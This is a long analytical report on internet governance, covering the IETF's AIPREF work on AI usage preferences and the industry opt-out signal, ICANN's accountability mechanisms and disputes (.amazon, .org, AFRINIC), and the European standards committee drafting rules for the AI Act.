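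The IAB held a workshop on the problem in September 2024, and the IETF chartered AIPREF four months later. The charter, in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, gives the group two main tasks: defining a vocabulary for preferences and specifying how to attach them to content. It excludes technical enforcement and auditing of AI training. AIPREF can therefore complete its charter without giving publishers a way to check whether developers complied.

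### Three categories and how they overlap

Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the September version of the group's draft, define three categories of use.

| Category | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI training (`train-ai`) | Using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model | Training models that perform only non-generative tasks, such as ranking |
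| AI use (`ai-use`) | Giving content to a generative model as input, for example to answer a question | Content that the user provides directly |
| Search (`search`) | Selecting pages and sending users to them, with a link and any excerpts that help users judge relevance | Generated summaries |

A recipe site might declare `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y`. A search engine could then list the recipe with a title, an excerpt and a link. It could also train a model on the recipe to improve its rankings, because the search category overrides the other two if the model is used only for search. A chatbot that followed the declaration would not fetch the recipe and rewrite it in an answer. If a user pasted the recipe into the chatbot, the AI use category would not apply. The group has not decided what should happen if the user pastes only the web address.

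A site can leave any category blank, which makes the preference unknown. Keller and Thomson do not specify a default for unknown preferences, so a developer can treat a blank as permission. If a page carries conflicting statements, the more restrictive one applies, although a contract can override it. They write that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences".

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) describes two ways to attach a preference. A server can send it in a new `Content-Usage` header with each page, or a site can add a `Content-Usage` rule to robots.txt. A site could let crawlers fetch everything, refuse training in general, and allow it for one folder. This separates permission to fetch from permission to use, which robots.txt has never done. The preference that applies is the one in force when a crawler fetches a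 page, so a new refusal does not cover copies that a company already has.

A publisher can see in its server logs that a crawler fetched a forbidden page, but it can't see what the company later did with a page the crawler was allowed to fetch, so misuse of that page is harder to prove.

### Where agreement stopped

The IETF initially set an ambitious timetable for AIPREF, wanting both documents ready for the IESG's review by August 2025. At a meeting in Madrid that July, participants aimed for something good enough to ship quickly rather than a perfect text, according to minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences*. Most of the discussion there concerned a category for AI use. Open Future (2026), a European digital policy group, reports that several vocal participants kept arguing on the mailing list against including it. The definitions of training, by contrast, had barely changed since the first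 draft.

The group's last call on the vocabulary ended on 18 September 2025. Objections in the IETF's *WG Last Call* (2025) concerned the definition of AI, the meaning of a blank preference, and whether a category for all automated processing was too broad. The last call did not produce consensus, and the IETF moved both deadlines back a year. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), co-chair Mark Nottingham said in March 2026 that the group had removed many of the contentious terms, and that it made progress at its special meetings but little between them.

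The arguments at a three-day meeting in April show why compromise was difficult. Some participants said that a preference about retrieval, in which an AI system fetches pages to compose an answer, was critical for publishers. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), they cited data suggesting that this kind of crawling was replacing ordinary search traffic and cutting visits to small sites. They also feared for their reputations if a chatbot merged several recipes into one bad dish and attributed it to them. Another participant objected that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web.

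Search companies objected because their ranking systems train and run AI models throughout, so a simple ban on AI would also damage ordinary search results. Microsoft proposed preferences that would govern what a system displays but not its internal processing. This is easier to implement, but publishers would have to accept uses they cannot observe. Libraries and universities wanted the text to list legitimate reasons for ignoring a preference, such as research or accessibility. Opponents replied that writing such exceptions exceeded the charter.

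The definition of training was also less settled than it had seemed. In a poll, participants at the April meeting strongly favoured a broad definition that covered AI models in general. Some feared that a narrow one would let a company train a model for a non-generative purpose and later use it to generate text. By September the draft had returned to covering only generative models, and it exempted models that perform only non-generative tasks, even if they are capable of others. A poll does not establish rough consensus, but publishers who left the April meeting satisfied had reason to be disappointed.

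An AI developer that dislikes the proposed limits on AI use can go on as before while the IETF group argues, so delay mainly harms publishers. The August 2026 deadlines also passed, and the September draft includes a warning that it does not reflect consensus. In early November the group was choosing a date for another meeting in February 2027.

### Four companies go first

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, published his own proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced at about the same time that they would support it. Under the proposal, publishers write a special name where robots.txt normally names a crawler. This name stands for AI training as a whole, so a publisher can refuse training by every participating company in two lines. Existing software can read the format. A file without the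 special name expresses no training preference, even if it has a general rule for all crawlers.

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that the proposal is an individual draft with no formal status. Cooper, a former IETF chair, thinks this may not matter. If the largest search and AI companies read the signal and websites adopt it, it may become the usual method whatever AIPREF decides. She adds that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all been active in AIPREF, while OpenAI had contributed little.

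Publishers objected to both the method and the content. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, accused the companies of using their collective weight "to force a new de facto standard in place". The signal covers training, on which the companies had the least to lose, and leaves out AI use. There is also no equivalent signal for search, although Google and Microsoft control nearly all of the search market and could have added one. The companies could reply that AIPREF had debated the definition of training for almost two years, and that publishers would otherwise have had to wait longer for any shared signal.

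The same signal will also have different effects at different companies. If a site refuses training and has no separate rule for Google-Extended, Google will apply the refusal to Google-Extended, which also controls whether Gemini may consult the site when answering a question. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* found no way in Google's documentation to refuse one use and allow the other. Microsoft offers a separate setting for use in answers. OpenAI promises to respect refusals of "foundational generative AI training", which TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* considers narrower than the IETF definition. Anthropic has begun to implement the signal, OpenAI promises to do so within months, and Microsoft and Google plan to start in 2027. Meta has welcomed the idea without committing to it.

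The same Digiday article offers evidence that promises of this kind mean little, though the evidence is weaker than it appears. ScalePost, a measurement firm, counted roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days from the four companies' crawlers to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. But a crawler can keep its copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so it need not fetch the file again before each page. And 0.15% of 1 billion is 1.5 million requests, or about 1,000 per property per day across 50 properties. That average does not suggest neglect, though some crawlers may never check the file.

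Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company for independent publishers, makes the better objection that none of the four companies has promised to stop buying data from others who ignore the signal, or to stop using open collections of web pages such as Common Crawl. A developer could honour every refusal its own crawler reads and still train on articles whose publishers had refused, by getting them from another source.

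### Blocking, licensing and the law

Some publishers have stopped relying on requests. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, blocks AI crawlers by default for its customers, so crawlers it recognises never receive the page. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and web companies launched in 2025, lets a site link from robots.txt to machine-readable licence terms. These can require payment for each crawl or each time a model uses the content in an answer. The Indian Express' *How a new standard could make it easier for publishers* describes RSL as a way for publishers to charge crawlers. Publishers still need a blocking service or a court to enforce payment.

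Blocking a crawler works badly when a site depends on the company that runs it. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* quotes a finding by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl them for search. In June 2026 the CMA imposed a binding requirement on Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features without losing their place in ordinary results. Howell's *Google Opt-Outs* (2026) calls this the first antitrust intervention of its kind in the world. Google extended the opt-out setting to sites worldwide in August. The CMA obtained in months part of what publishers had failed to get from AIPREF, though only from one company.

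EU law affects training more directly. A 2019 directive allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Signatories to the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, commit to following robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals. According to Cooper, work on the code helped prompt AIPREF.

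This gives the IETF's definitions a weight that W3C's never had, and gives people more reason to fight over them. The definitions also don't fully match the law. An earlier IETF draft had a category for text and data mining, the activity named in the directive, but the group removed it. Under the current draft, a publisher who writes only `train-ai=n` refuses the training of generative models, while the directive would let it reserve its rights over many other kinds of mining.

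### How to tell whether the law made the difference

GPC seems to have succeeded where Do Not Track failed because a law stood behind it, but it is also a narrower request, which makes it easier to honour. A cleaner test would send GPC to the same websites from California and from a state with no such law, and compare what data reaches advertisers. If sites responded only to Californians, the legal duty would be the likely cause. If they responded everywhere, a jump in compliance soon after the Sephora settlement would suggest fear of enforcement, while steady growth from 2020 would fit better with customer pressure or improved software. The test should measure actual changes in data flows, because sites may not do everything their privacy policies say.

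Threatening legislation is evidently less effective than passing it. The FTC's warnings brought advertisers into the W3C group and secured the DAA's promise, but no statute followed and the DAA did not keep its promise.

Some evidence suggests that regulation encouraged companies to support the new signal for AI preferences. Google attributed its support partly to feedback from regulators and described the proposal as consistent with the EU code, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. The four supporters had all signed the code, while Meta had refused to sign when it appeared in 2025. But five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and Meta must comply with the AI Act whether or not it signs. Copyright lawsuits in the United States also gave all five a reason to look cooperative. The evidence would be stronger if developers honoured refusals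 from European publishers but ignored them elsewhere, or if developers with no European business ignored all refusals.

Someone would also have to check whether the companies comply. Researchers could publish invented facts on matched sets of pages, half with a refusal and half without, and test later models on those facts. If a model could reproduce many facts from the unrestricted pages and almost none from the others, its developer was probably honouring the signal. The method would miss small violations, since a model may not retain a fact that appeared only once in its training data. The researchers would also have to keep the facts from spreading to other sites.

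## ICANN and the regional registries: accountability and the role of governments

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's directory of names. It is a Californian non-profit and cannot make law, but companies worldwide have to follow its rules because a website that drops out of the directory becomes almost impossible to find. A website that ignores a Do Not Track signal, by contrast, can keep its visitors. ICANN spent its first eighteen years trying to become accountable without coming under government control. The regional registries, which hand out internet addresses, answer mainly to their own members, an arrangement that broke down in Africa.

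### Power through contracts

A DNS lookup for example.org begins with the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .fr, and the servers that hold its records. ICANN coordinates what goes into this file. A network could use a different root zone, but its users might then reach different sites under the same names, so almost every network uses ICANN's.

This gives ICANN something valuable to withhold. A registry, the company that runs a generic domain such as .org, must sign a contract with ICANN. Registrars, which sell individual names to the public, must sign one too, and they pass some of its terms on to their customers. One of these terms, in force since 1999, lets trademark owners ask a private panel to take a domain name away from someone who registered it in bad faith. The holder may never have heard of ICANN, but accepted the procedure when buying the name.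 Fees from registries and registrars provide most of ICANN's income.

The registries and registrars under contract to ICANN also help write the rules. Policy for generic domains comes from the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), whose council votes in two houses. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in one house, and other businesses and non-commercial users hold most of the thirteen in the other. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), a policy needs a majority in both houses, so the contracted companies can block any policy that would bind them but can't pass one alone.

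ICANN's board can get around some deadlocks by imposing temporary rules. By 2018, ICANN's community had argued for well over a decade about how much personal data registrars should publish about domain owners. EU data protection law was about to restrict what they could publish, and the community had no agreed policy, so the board imposed temporary rules a week before the law took effect. Such rules can last no more than a year, which gave the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) a deadline for agreeing on a replacement.

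ICANN has less control over internet addresses. It hands large blocks of them to five regional registries, which make their own policies and distribute the addresses to network operators. The operators are members of the registries and pay them fees.

### The search for someone to answer to

Before ICANN, a few researchers working under US government contracts managed the root zone. In a 1998 policy statement known as the White Paper, the US Commerce Department proposed to hand the job to a private non-profit and end American control by 30 September 2000. ICANN formed in autumn 1998, but the Commerce Department did not give up control until October 2016, sixteen years after the planned date.

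ICANN originally planned to have an "at-large" membership of ordinary internet users elect nine of its board members. In 2000 it held an online vote for five of them, one for each world region. Anyone over 16 with an email and a postal address could register, and 34,035 people voted. Asia-Pacific supplied 17,745 of the votes and Africa 130, but each region elected one director. European and North American voters chose two outspoken critics of ICANN, Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and the engineer Karl Auerbach. Auerbach later had to sue ICANN to inspect its corporate records, and he won.

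The election let users fill a few board seats, but the voters were a tiny, self-selected share of internet users, and a company or a national campaign could sign up supporters. In Scharpf's terms, ICANN had no *demos* to represent. In 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, declared the experiment a failure and proposed that governments choose a third of the board. The board refused to give governments those seats but abolished the elections. A nominating committee, drawn mostly from ICANN's own constituent groups, then chose about half the directors.

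That left the US government as the main outside check. The Commerce Department held a contract with ICANN and had to authorise every change to the root zone. Approval was normally routine, but other governments resented one country having this power. They saw some evidence that it could matter in 2005, when the department, after complaints from American conservative groups, asked ICANN to delay approval of .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. Other governments also objected to the domain, and ICANN rejected it in 2007. ICANN approved .xxx only in 2011, after an independent panel found that the rejection broke ICANN's own rules.

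This resentment became a diplomatic dispute at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in two stages in 2003 and 2005. Many governments claimed that only states could make public policy for the internet. The summit left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no power to make decisions. According to Mueller's keynote for the Internet Governance Project, ICANN's supporters switched from the word "privatization" to "multistakeholder" during this dispute.

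Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made the US government's special role harder to defend. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its contract, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. ICANN's participants then spent two years designing a replacement for American oversight. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

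### The Empowered Community

The replacement is the Empowered Community, an association of five groups within ICANN. They are the GNSO and the groups that represent the regional address registries, the managers of country domains, individual users (the At-Large Advisory Committee, or ALAC) and governments.

The association has a legal form because a committee without one might have struggled to enforce its decisions in court. A transition proposal published by ICANN (2016) made the association the "sole designator" of directors, which gave it a statutory power under California law to appoint and remove them. Each director except the president has to sign a resignation letter in advance, which takes effect if the community removes them.

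ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* lists nine powers. The community can remove one director or recall the whole board, inspect ICANN's records, and reject budgets and strategic plans. It can also reject ordinary bylaw changes, and changes to the most important bylaws need its approval. If the board ignores a valid decision, the community can seek mediation or go to court.

A rejection has to pass several stages, each with a short deadline:

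1. After the board announces its decision, anyone has 21 days to ask one of the five groups to petition against it.
2. If a group agrees, it has seven more days to find a second group to support the petition.
3. The community then holds a public forum, normally within 21 days.
4. The five groups have another 21 days to decide. Rejecting an ordinary bylaw change takes three groups in favour and no more than one against. Rejecting a budget takes four in favour.

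In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change that ALAC considered a threat to ICANN's accountability. The bylaws require teams chosen by ICANN's own constituent groups to review its transparency, security and other matters at least every five years, and three of these reviews were overdue. The change would let the board suspend them while ICANN redesigned the whole review system. The committee calculated in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the next findings on accountability might not appear until September 2029, nine years after the last ones. Its chair, Jonathan Zuck, argued in a letter that ICANN might do better to remain in breach of its bylaws than to rewrite them in this way.

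ALAC needed one more group to support the petition, but none did. Minutes from the GNSO Council (2026) record that internet service providers shared ALAC's concern about the delays but did not want to undermine the redesign halfway through. Non-commercial users agreed with some of ALAC's points but not with the petition. The registries supported the bylaw change. Members also complained that they had only seven days to respond. The process ended at the second stage on 10 June, so there was no forum and no final vote.

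The petition's failure shows how hard the process is to use, though it does not prove that the process is broken, since the other groups had reasons for disagreeing with ALAC. A board decision stands unless several groups with different interests, relying on volunteers, mobilise against it within weeks. ALAC had also failed in 2025 to get the accountability review restarted. Avri Doria, a long-time participant, said at a forum the day after the petition failed that she had taken part in several unsuccessful appeals to the community but was still glad that the process existed, according to a transcript from ICANN (2026).

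### Independent review

A person or company that ICANN has harmed can bring a claim through the independent review process. The claimant and ICANN each choose one member of a three-person panel, and those two choose the third. The panel decides whether ICANN's board or staff broke its bylaws or articles of incorporation. Since the 2016 reforms, its decisions have been binding, and a claimant can ask a court to enforce them.

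A panel's powers are still narrow. It can declare that ICANN broke its rules, but it cannot overrule the board's reasonable business judgements. ICANN pays the administrative costs, and each side normally pays its own lawyers. The bylaws also exclude disputes over country domains and internet addresses, so independent review was not available when Africa's address registry broke down amid litigation.

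Independent review comes closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than anything in the IETF, where fellow participants hear the appeals. The panel's members come from outside ICANN, and ICANN must answer the claim and can lose. The ruling may not, however, have consequences that matter to the claimant.

### Governments as advisers

Governments take part in ICANN through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which any national government may join. The GAC's liaison can speak at board meetings but cannot vote. Governments do not control any board seats, and serving officials cannot be directors.

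ICANN's board cannot easily ignore advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) when governments agree. If the GAC adopts advice without a formal objection from any member, the board can reject it only with at least 60% of its votes, which means ten of its 16 voting directors. The board must also try to negotiate a solution with the GAC and explain its final decision. A formal objection from a single government removes the 60% requirement, the other governments' strongest source of influence, but the board must still consider the advice.

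The designers of the 2016 reforms worried that governments could use their power twice, first to demand a board decision and then, as members of the Empowered Community, to help protect it. The bylaws therefore remove the vote of the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) when the community challenges a decision based on the GAC's consensus advice, and lower the number of groups needed to reject the decision from four to three.

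Some governments wanted much more than an advisory role. In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed that all states should have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal after strong opposition, but the dispute over the treaty continued.

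The final treaty did not mention ICANN. Western governments objected mainly to articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which they feared could justify controls on content. They also objected to an attached, non-binding resolution that gave all governments an equal role in internet governance. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did, including Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Brazil, South Africa and Nigeria. The 55 that did not sign at the conference included the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the EU countries, as well as India and Kenya.

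Brazil, South Africa, Mexico and South Korea all signed the treaty, so the division was not simply between democracies and dictatorships. Many developing countries had practical reasons to prefer the ITU, where each state has a vote and diplomats know the procedure. The treaty left ICANN's powers unchanged, but it exposed an inconsistency in the American position. Mueller argues that Washington could not convincingly oppose government control of the internet while its own contract with ICANN gave the US government control over the root zone.

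### .amazon: whether advice needs a reason

In 2012 Amazon applied to run .amazon during ICANN's largest expansion of top-level domains. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its people. Amazon replied that it owned the trademark in many countries and that no international law reserved the name for governments.

The United States initially prevented ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) from reaching consensus against the application for .amazon, but in July 2013 it decided to stay neutral. The GAC then advised ICANN, without giving reasons, to reject the application, and the board did so in 2014.

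Amazon requested an independent review and won it in 2017 by two votes to one. The panel found that the board had deferred to the GAC without checking whether there was a good public policy reason for the rejection. It recommended that the board reconsider the application, but did not award Amazon the domain. Later that year, the GAC softened its position and asked ICANN to help the two sides find a mutually acceptable solution.

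Amazon and the eight countries of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization never reached an agreement over the .amazon domain. The countries wanted a share in running it. Amazon refused but offered to block names of cultural importance and let the countries use a few names of their own. In May 2019 ICANN's board accepted Amazon's offer over the countries' objections, and the domain went into the root zone in 2020.

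The case tests the advisory model well because eight governments with a direct interest opposed a single company and lost. Their advice delayed the company for years and won some concessions, but it was not a veto. A supporter of ICANN can say that the review panel made the board justify itself. The governments could reply that a private board in California had decided who may profit from the name of their region, and that their voters could not remove its members.

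### .org: an outside regulator intervenes

The Internet Society, the IETF's parent non-profit, owns the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org. In November 2019 it agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Millions of charities, campaign groups and other organisations used .org addresses. Earlier that year ICANN had removed the limits on what the registry could charge for them, although almost all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change.

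Charities feared that the new owner would raise prices to repay its investors and pay off the $360 million it planned to borrow. Some also feared that it would give in more easily to governments demanding the removal of a site. Ethos offered to limit price increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years and to create a council to protect free expression. The Internet Society argued that the sale would give it a secure endowment for its work.

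The Empowered Community had no power over the sale, because the decisions it can reject do not include approving or refusing a registry's new owner. The registry's contract did require ICANN's consent, and the board could in theory have treated this as a routine check on the buyer's finances.

The strongest outside pressure came from California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises the state's non-profit corporations. He asked ICANN for documents in January 2020. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect Californians and the non-profit community. ICANN postponed its decision and then refused consent on 30 April. It cited the debt, the change from a non-profit to a for-profit owner, and doubts about the proposed council's independence.

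Becerra's letter probably affected the outcome, since it arrived the day before the board was due to decide. It cannot be the whole explanation, because charities, members of Congress and some of ICANN's own participants had protested for months. Unlike the protesters, Becerra had legal authority over ICANN. The federal government had given up its contract with ICANN in 2016, but ICANN was still a California corporation and so answered to the state's attorney general. This helped charities everywhere in 2020, but a charity in Kenya had no vote for the office that protected it, and a later attorney general might have different priorities.

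### AFRINIC: a registry without a board

The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), based in Mauritius, is the regional address registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean. From 2022 to 2025 it had no functioning board, so nobody had the authority to make many of its decisions.

AFRINIC's trouble began when other regions ran short of the older IPv4 addresses, and those it had distributed cheaply became valuable elsewhere. In 2019 an investigation revealed that someone had misappropriated millions of addresses from its records, and a senior employee was suspected. AFRINIC then began to check how its members used their addresses.

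One of those members was Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles and led by Lu Heng, the critic of multistakeholder processes who also runs LARUS. It held 6.2 million addresses. According to *China, AFRINIC, and the Dangerous Precedent That Could Destabilize the Global Internet*, a strongly partisan CircleID article, the North American registry found in 2021 that most of the addresses were used outside Africa and that the company was mainly leasing them out. At $30 each, a plausible market price in recent years, they would be worth $186 million.

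AFRINIC argued that Cloud Innovation was no longer using the addresses for the purposes for which it had obtained them, and moved to end its membership and take them back. Cloud Innovation replied that the rules did not confine it to Africa and that a registry should keep records rather than police its customers' businesses. It sued, and in July 2021 a Mauritian court froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts. The registry struggled to pay its staff until the court lifted the freeze some months later.

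More lawsuits followed, including disputes over who could sit on the board. Directors' terms expired while court orders held up elections, and in 2022 the board no longer had enough members to act. AFRINIC then lost its chief executive, and without a board it could not appoint another. In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver to keep the registry running and organise an election. AFRINIC's staff continued to maintain the address records, so existing networks still worked.

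In the June 2025 election, some members discovered that other people had voted in their name, according to allAfrica's *Un nouveau conseil d'administration élu sous la supervision de la Commission électorale*. The organisers stopped the vote and then annulled it. ICANN warned the receiver that it might review whether AFRINIC still met the conditions for being a registry. Cloud Innovation called for AFRINIC's dissolution and asked the court to wind it up.

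The Mauritian government had mostly left the matter to the courts, but in July it designated AFRINIC a "declared company", a status that allows the state to investigate a company's affairs, and appointed a judge as inspector. On 5 September the Supreme Court ordered the receiver to hold a new election in the presence of the country's electoral commissioner, who normally runs national elections.

In this vote, members elected eight directors between 10 and 12 September, one of them unopposed. Of the 581 members registered for the election, 484 voted. But AFRINIC put its total membership at 2,625 a year later, so probably fewer than one member in five took part.

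AFRINIC has since recovered a good deal. Its board has started reviewing the bylaws and has appointed a chief executive, Mike Silber, who will take office on 1 January 2027. AFRINIC held a public policy meeting in Cape Town in November 2026. Otieno, AFRINIC's public relations manager, writes in *A hidden layer beneath Africa’s digital future* that the registry is "completing its return to full self-governance".

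AFRINIC may still be under legal threat. Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role* reports that in 2026 ICANN joined the case to wind up AFRINIC, arguing that a liquidator cannot distribute internet addresses because they are not AFRINIC's property. In May the Supreme Court temporarily barred Cloud Innovation and its affiliates from falsely claiming that the court had endorsed their leasing of AFRINIC addresses.

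Unlike the IETF's delays, AFRINIC's deadlock was not a dispute over which design to adopt. Cloud Innovation lost little from delay because it kept its addresses while the litigation continued, but AFRINIC lost its board. The deadlock was harder to resolve because the registry had no reliable way to replace directors when a court blocked an election, and no body above it could appoint temporary ones. ICANN's 2001 rules covered how to recognise a new regional registry but not how to withdraw recognition from a failing one. ICANN and the registries have since been working on new rules to fill that gap.

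### Whether delegation worked

Raustiala (2023), in *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*, asks why the United States gave away control of such a valuable resource. Governments often delegate work to an expert body but keep the power to take it back, as the United States did in its 1998 contract with ICANN. Its decision to give up control in 2016, however, was irrevocable. Raustiala calls this abdication and argues that it was deliberate. More and more governments were demanding multilateral control of the internet, and American oversight gave them a good argument. By giving up its own control, the United States made it harder for the ITU or a similar body to take over, and left ICANN to a community that mostly shared its preference for an open internet with little state intervention.

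On this account, delegation worked for the United States, whose private companies and engineers were likely to remain influential in ICANN. It less clearly worked for governments that wanted equal power with the United States but received advisory seats.

Mueller gives a different explanation, based on ICANN's task. Domain names were a new resource, and almost no government had established authority over them, so ICANN did not have to take power from an existing regulator. Everyone also benefited from a single set of names, which gave even hostile parties a reason to stay. ICANN's remit was narrow, and it could enforce its decisions through contracts. Mueller calls ICANN "a mess for its first 12 years" and concedes that parts of it are still ugly and inefficient, but he thinks all the known alternatives are worse.

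The first of the critics' two main complaints is about representation. ALAC claims to speak for more than six billion internet users, yet it chooses one of the board's sixteen voting members. The nominating committee picks eight, and users have no direct vote for any of them. ICANN offers many ways to take part, but they require time, English and patience with procedure, so people with a professional interest have an advantage.

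The second complaint is that claimants who win an independent review often gain little from it. Sophia Bekele gives examples in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. Her own company, DotConnectAfrica, proved that ICANN had broken its bylaws over its application for .africa, but a rival applicant with the African Union's support got the domain. Dot Registry won its case and $235,000 in costs, but not the three domains it had applied for. Namecheap, a registrar, challenged the removal of price limits on .org and other domains and won on transparency, but the contracts stayed the same. A dispute over .persiangulf lasted eleven years and ended in January 2026, when it emerged that the claimant had legally ceased to exist in 2018.

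Bekele has an obvious interest in the subject, and her list proves less than she claims. A panel decides whether ICANN followed its rules, and an applicant may be treated unfairly and still have the weaker application. Amazon also won a review, and it eventually got its domain. But her examples do show that the process is slow and that a successful claimant may have spent a great deal of money on a declaration, which few small organisations could afford. Charles Mok, whose article she was answering, accepted her examples but replied that civil society had at least had a place in ICANN from the beginning.

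ICANN has also tried to narrow its own accountability. One proposal, connected with a grant programme, would have made it easier to rule out appeals against its decisions. Domain Incite's *Community revolts over ICANN’s auction proceeds power grab* reports that registries, registrars and their usual opponents among business and trademark groups all objected that it was too broad. The best protection that ICANN's structure offers may be that these groups, which seldom agree, can resist together when a change threatens all of them. Too few of them were worried about the overdue reviews for this to happen.

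The UN's twenty-year review of its internet summit gave governments another chance to change the arrangement. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an outcome that reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach, made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and left ICANN's functions where they were. The forum is a place for discussion and still cannot make binding decisions, so governments gained no control over names or addresses.

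Many governments can achieve more through national law. Mueller points to EU cybersecurity rules that cover domain registries and registrars, and to US rules on reporting cyber incidents, from which ICANN sought an exemption. Registries cannot vote down these laws, which come from the governments that once defended ICANN against the UN.

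## European standards for the AI Act: private committees writing rules with legal effect

European standards bodies can write rules that take effect through legislation, whereas ICANN's rules reach companies through contracts. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit. Makers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable training data and allow human oversight, but the Act rarely specifies how much risk or bias is too much. The EU asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply that detail by 2025. Their first standard with legal effect under the Act arrived in October 2026, after legislators had postponed the high-risk duties. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate code of practice.

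### How a private text gains legal effect

CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies from 34 European countries, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. A *harmonised standard* is one that these bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In February 2026 the European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

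1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements to cover.
2. A technical committee writes a draft and puts it out for public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote.
3. The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on the revised text.
4. The Commission checks the text against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

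Publication creates a *presumption of conformity*. The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, needs a quality management system under Article 17 of the Act. If it follows the published standard, authorities must presume that it complies with that article unless they can show otherwise. A competitor may use its own method, but must prove that it is good enough. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its global turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, so most companies will prefer the standard even though it is voluntary.

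The Commission also has seven officials registered as observers on the AI committee, where they explain the law but have no vote. In February 2025 a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Once a standard is referenced in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

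### National votes, company experts

CEN and CENELEC set up the AI committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Its experts, who must each be nominated by a national standards body, draft the standards in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts, following positions that "mirror committees" in their own countries have agreed.

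Companies therefore have no votes of their own on JTC 21. They do vote at ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, but the Commission left ETSI out of its AI request. The Commission reportedly thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

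JTC 21 is still industry-led, because companies supply many of the people who write the texts and form the national positions. A company can pay to join the national body in every country where it has an office. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch mirror committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society, and the Dutch committee had more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. These figures may understate companies' influence, since many members do little. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

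Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, and the company hosted a meeting of the full committee at its Dublin office in February 2024. A head of delegation has to present the agreed national position and cannot vote for an employer's preference instead, but may have led the discussion that produced that position. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of meetings where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. The report does not show how often this happens, but a chair who doesn't know that the speakers are colleagues could mistake their agreement for consensus among countries.

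### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and in their code of conduct they tell participants not to reveal one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whom other members described as belonging to it. With a few more from conference pages and similar sources, it found 143 people in total.

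| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

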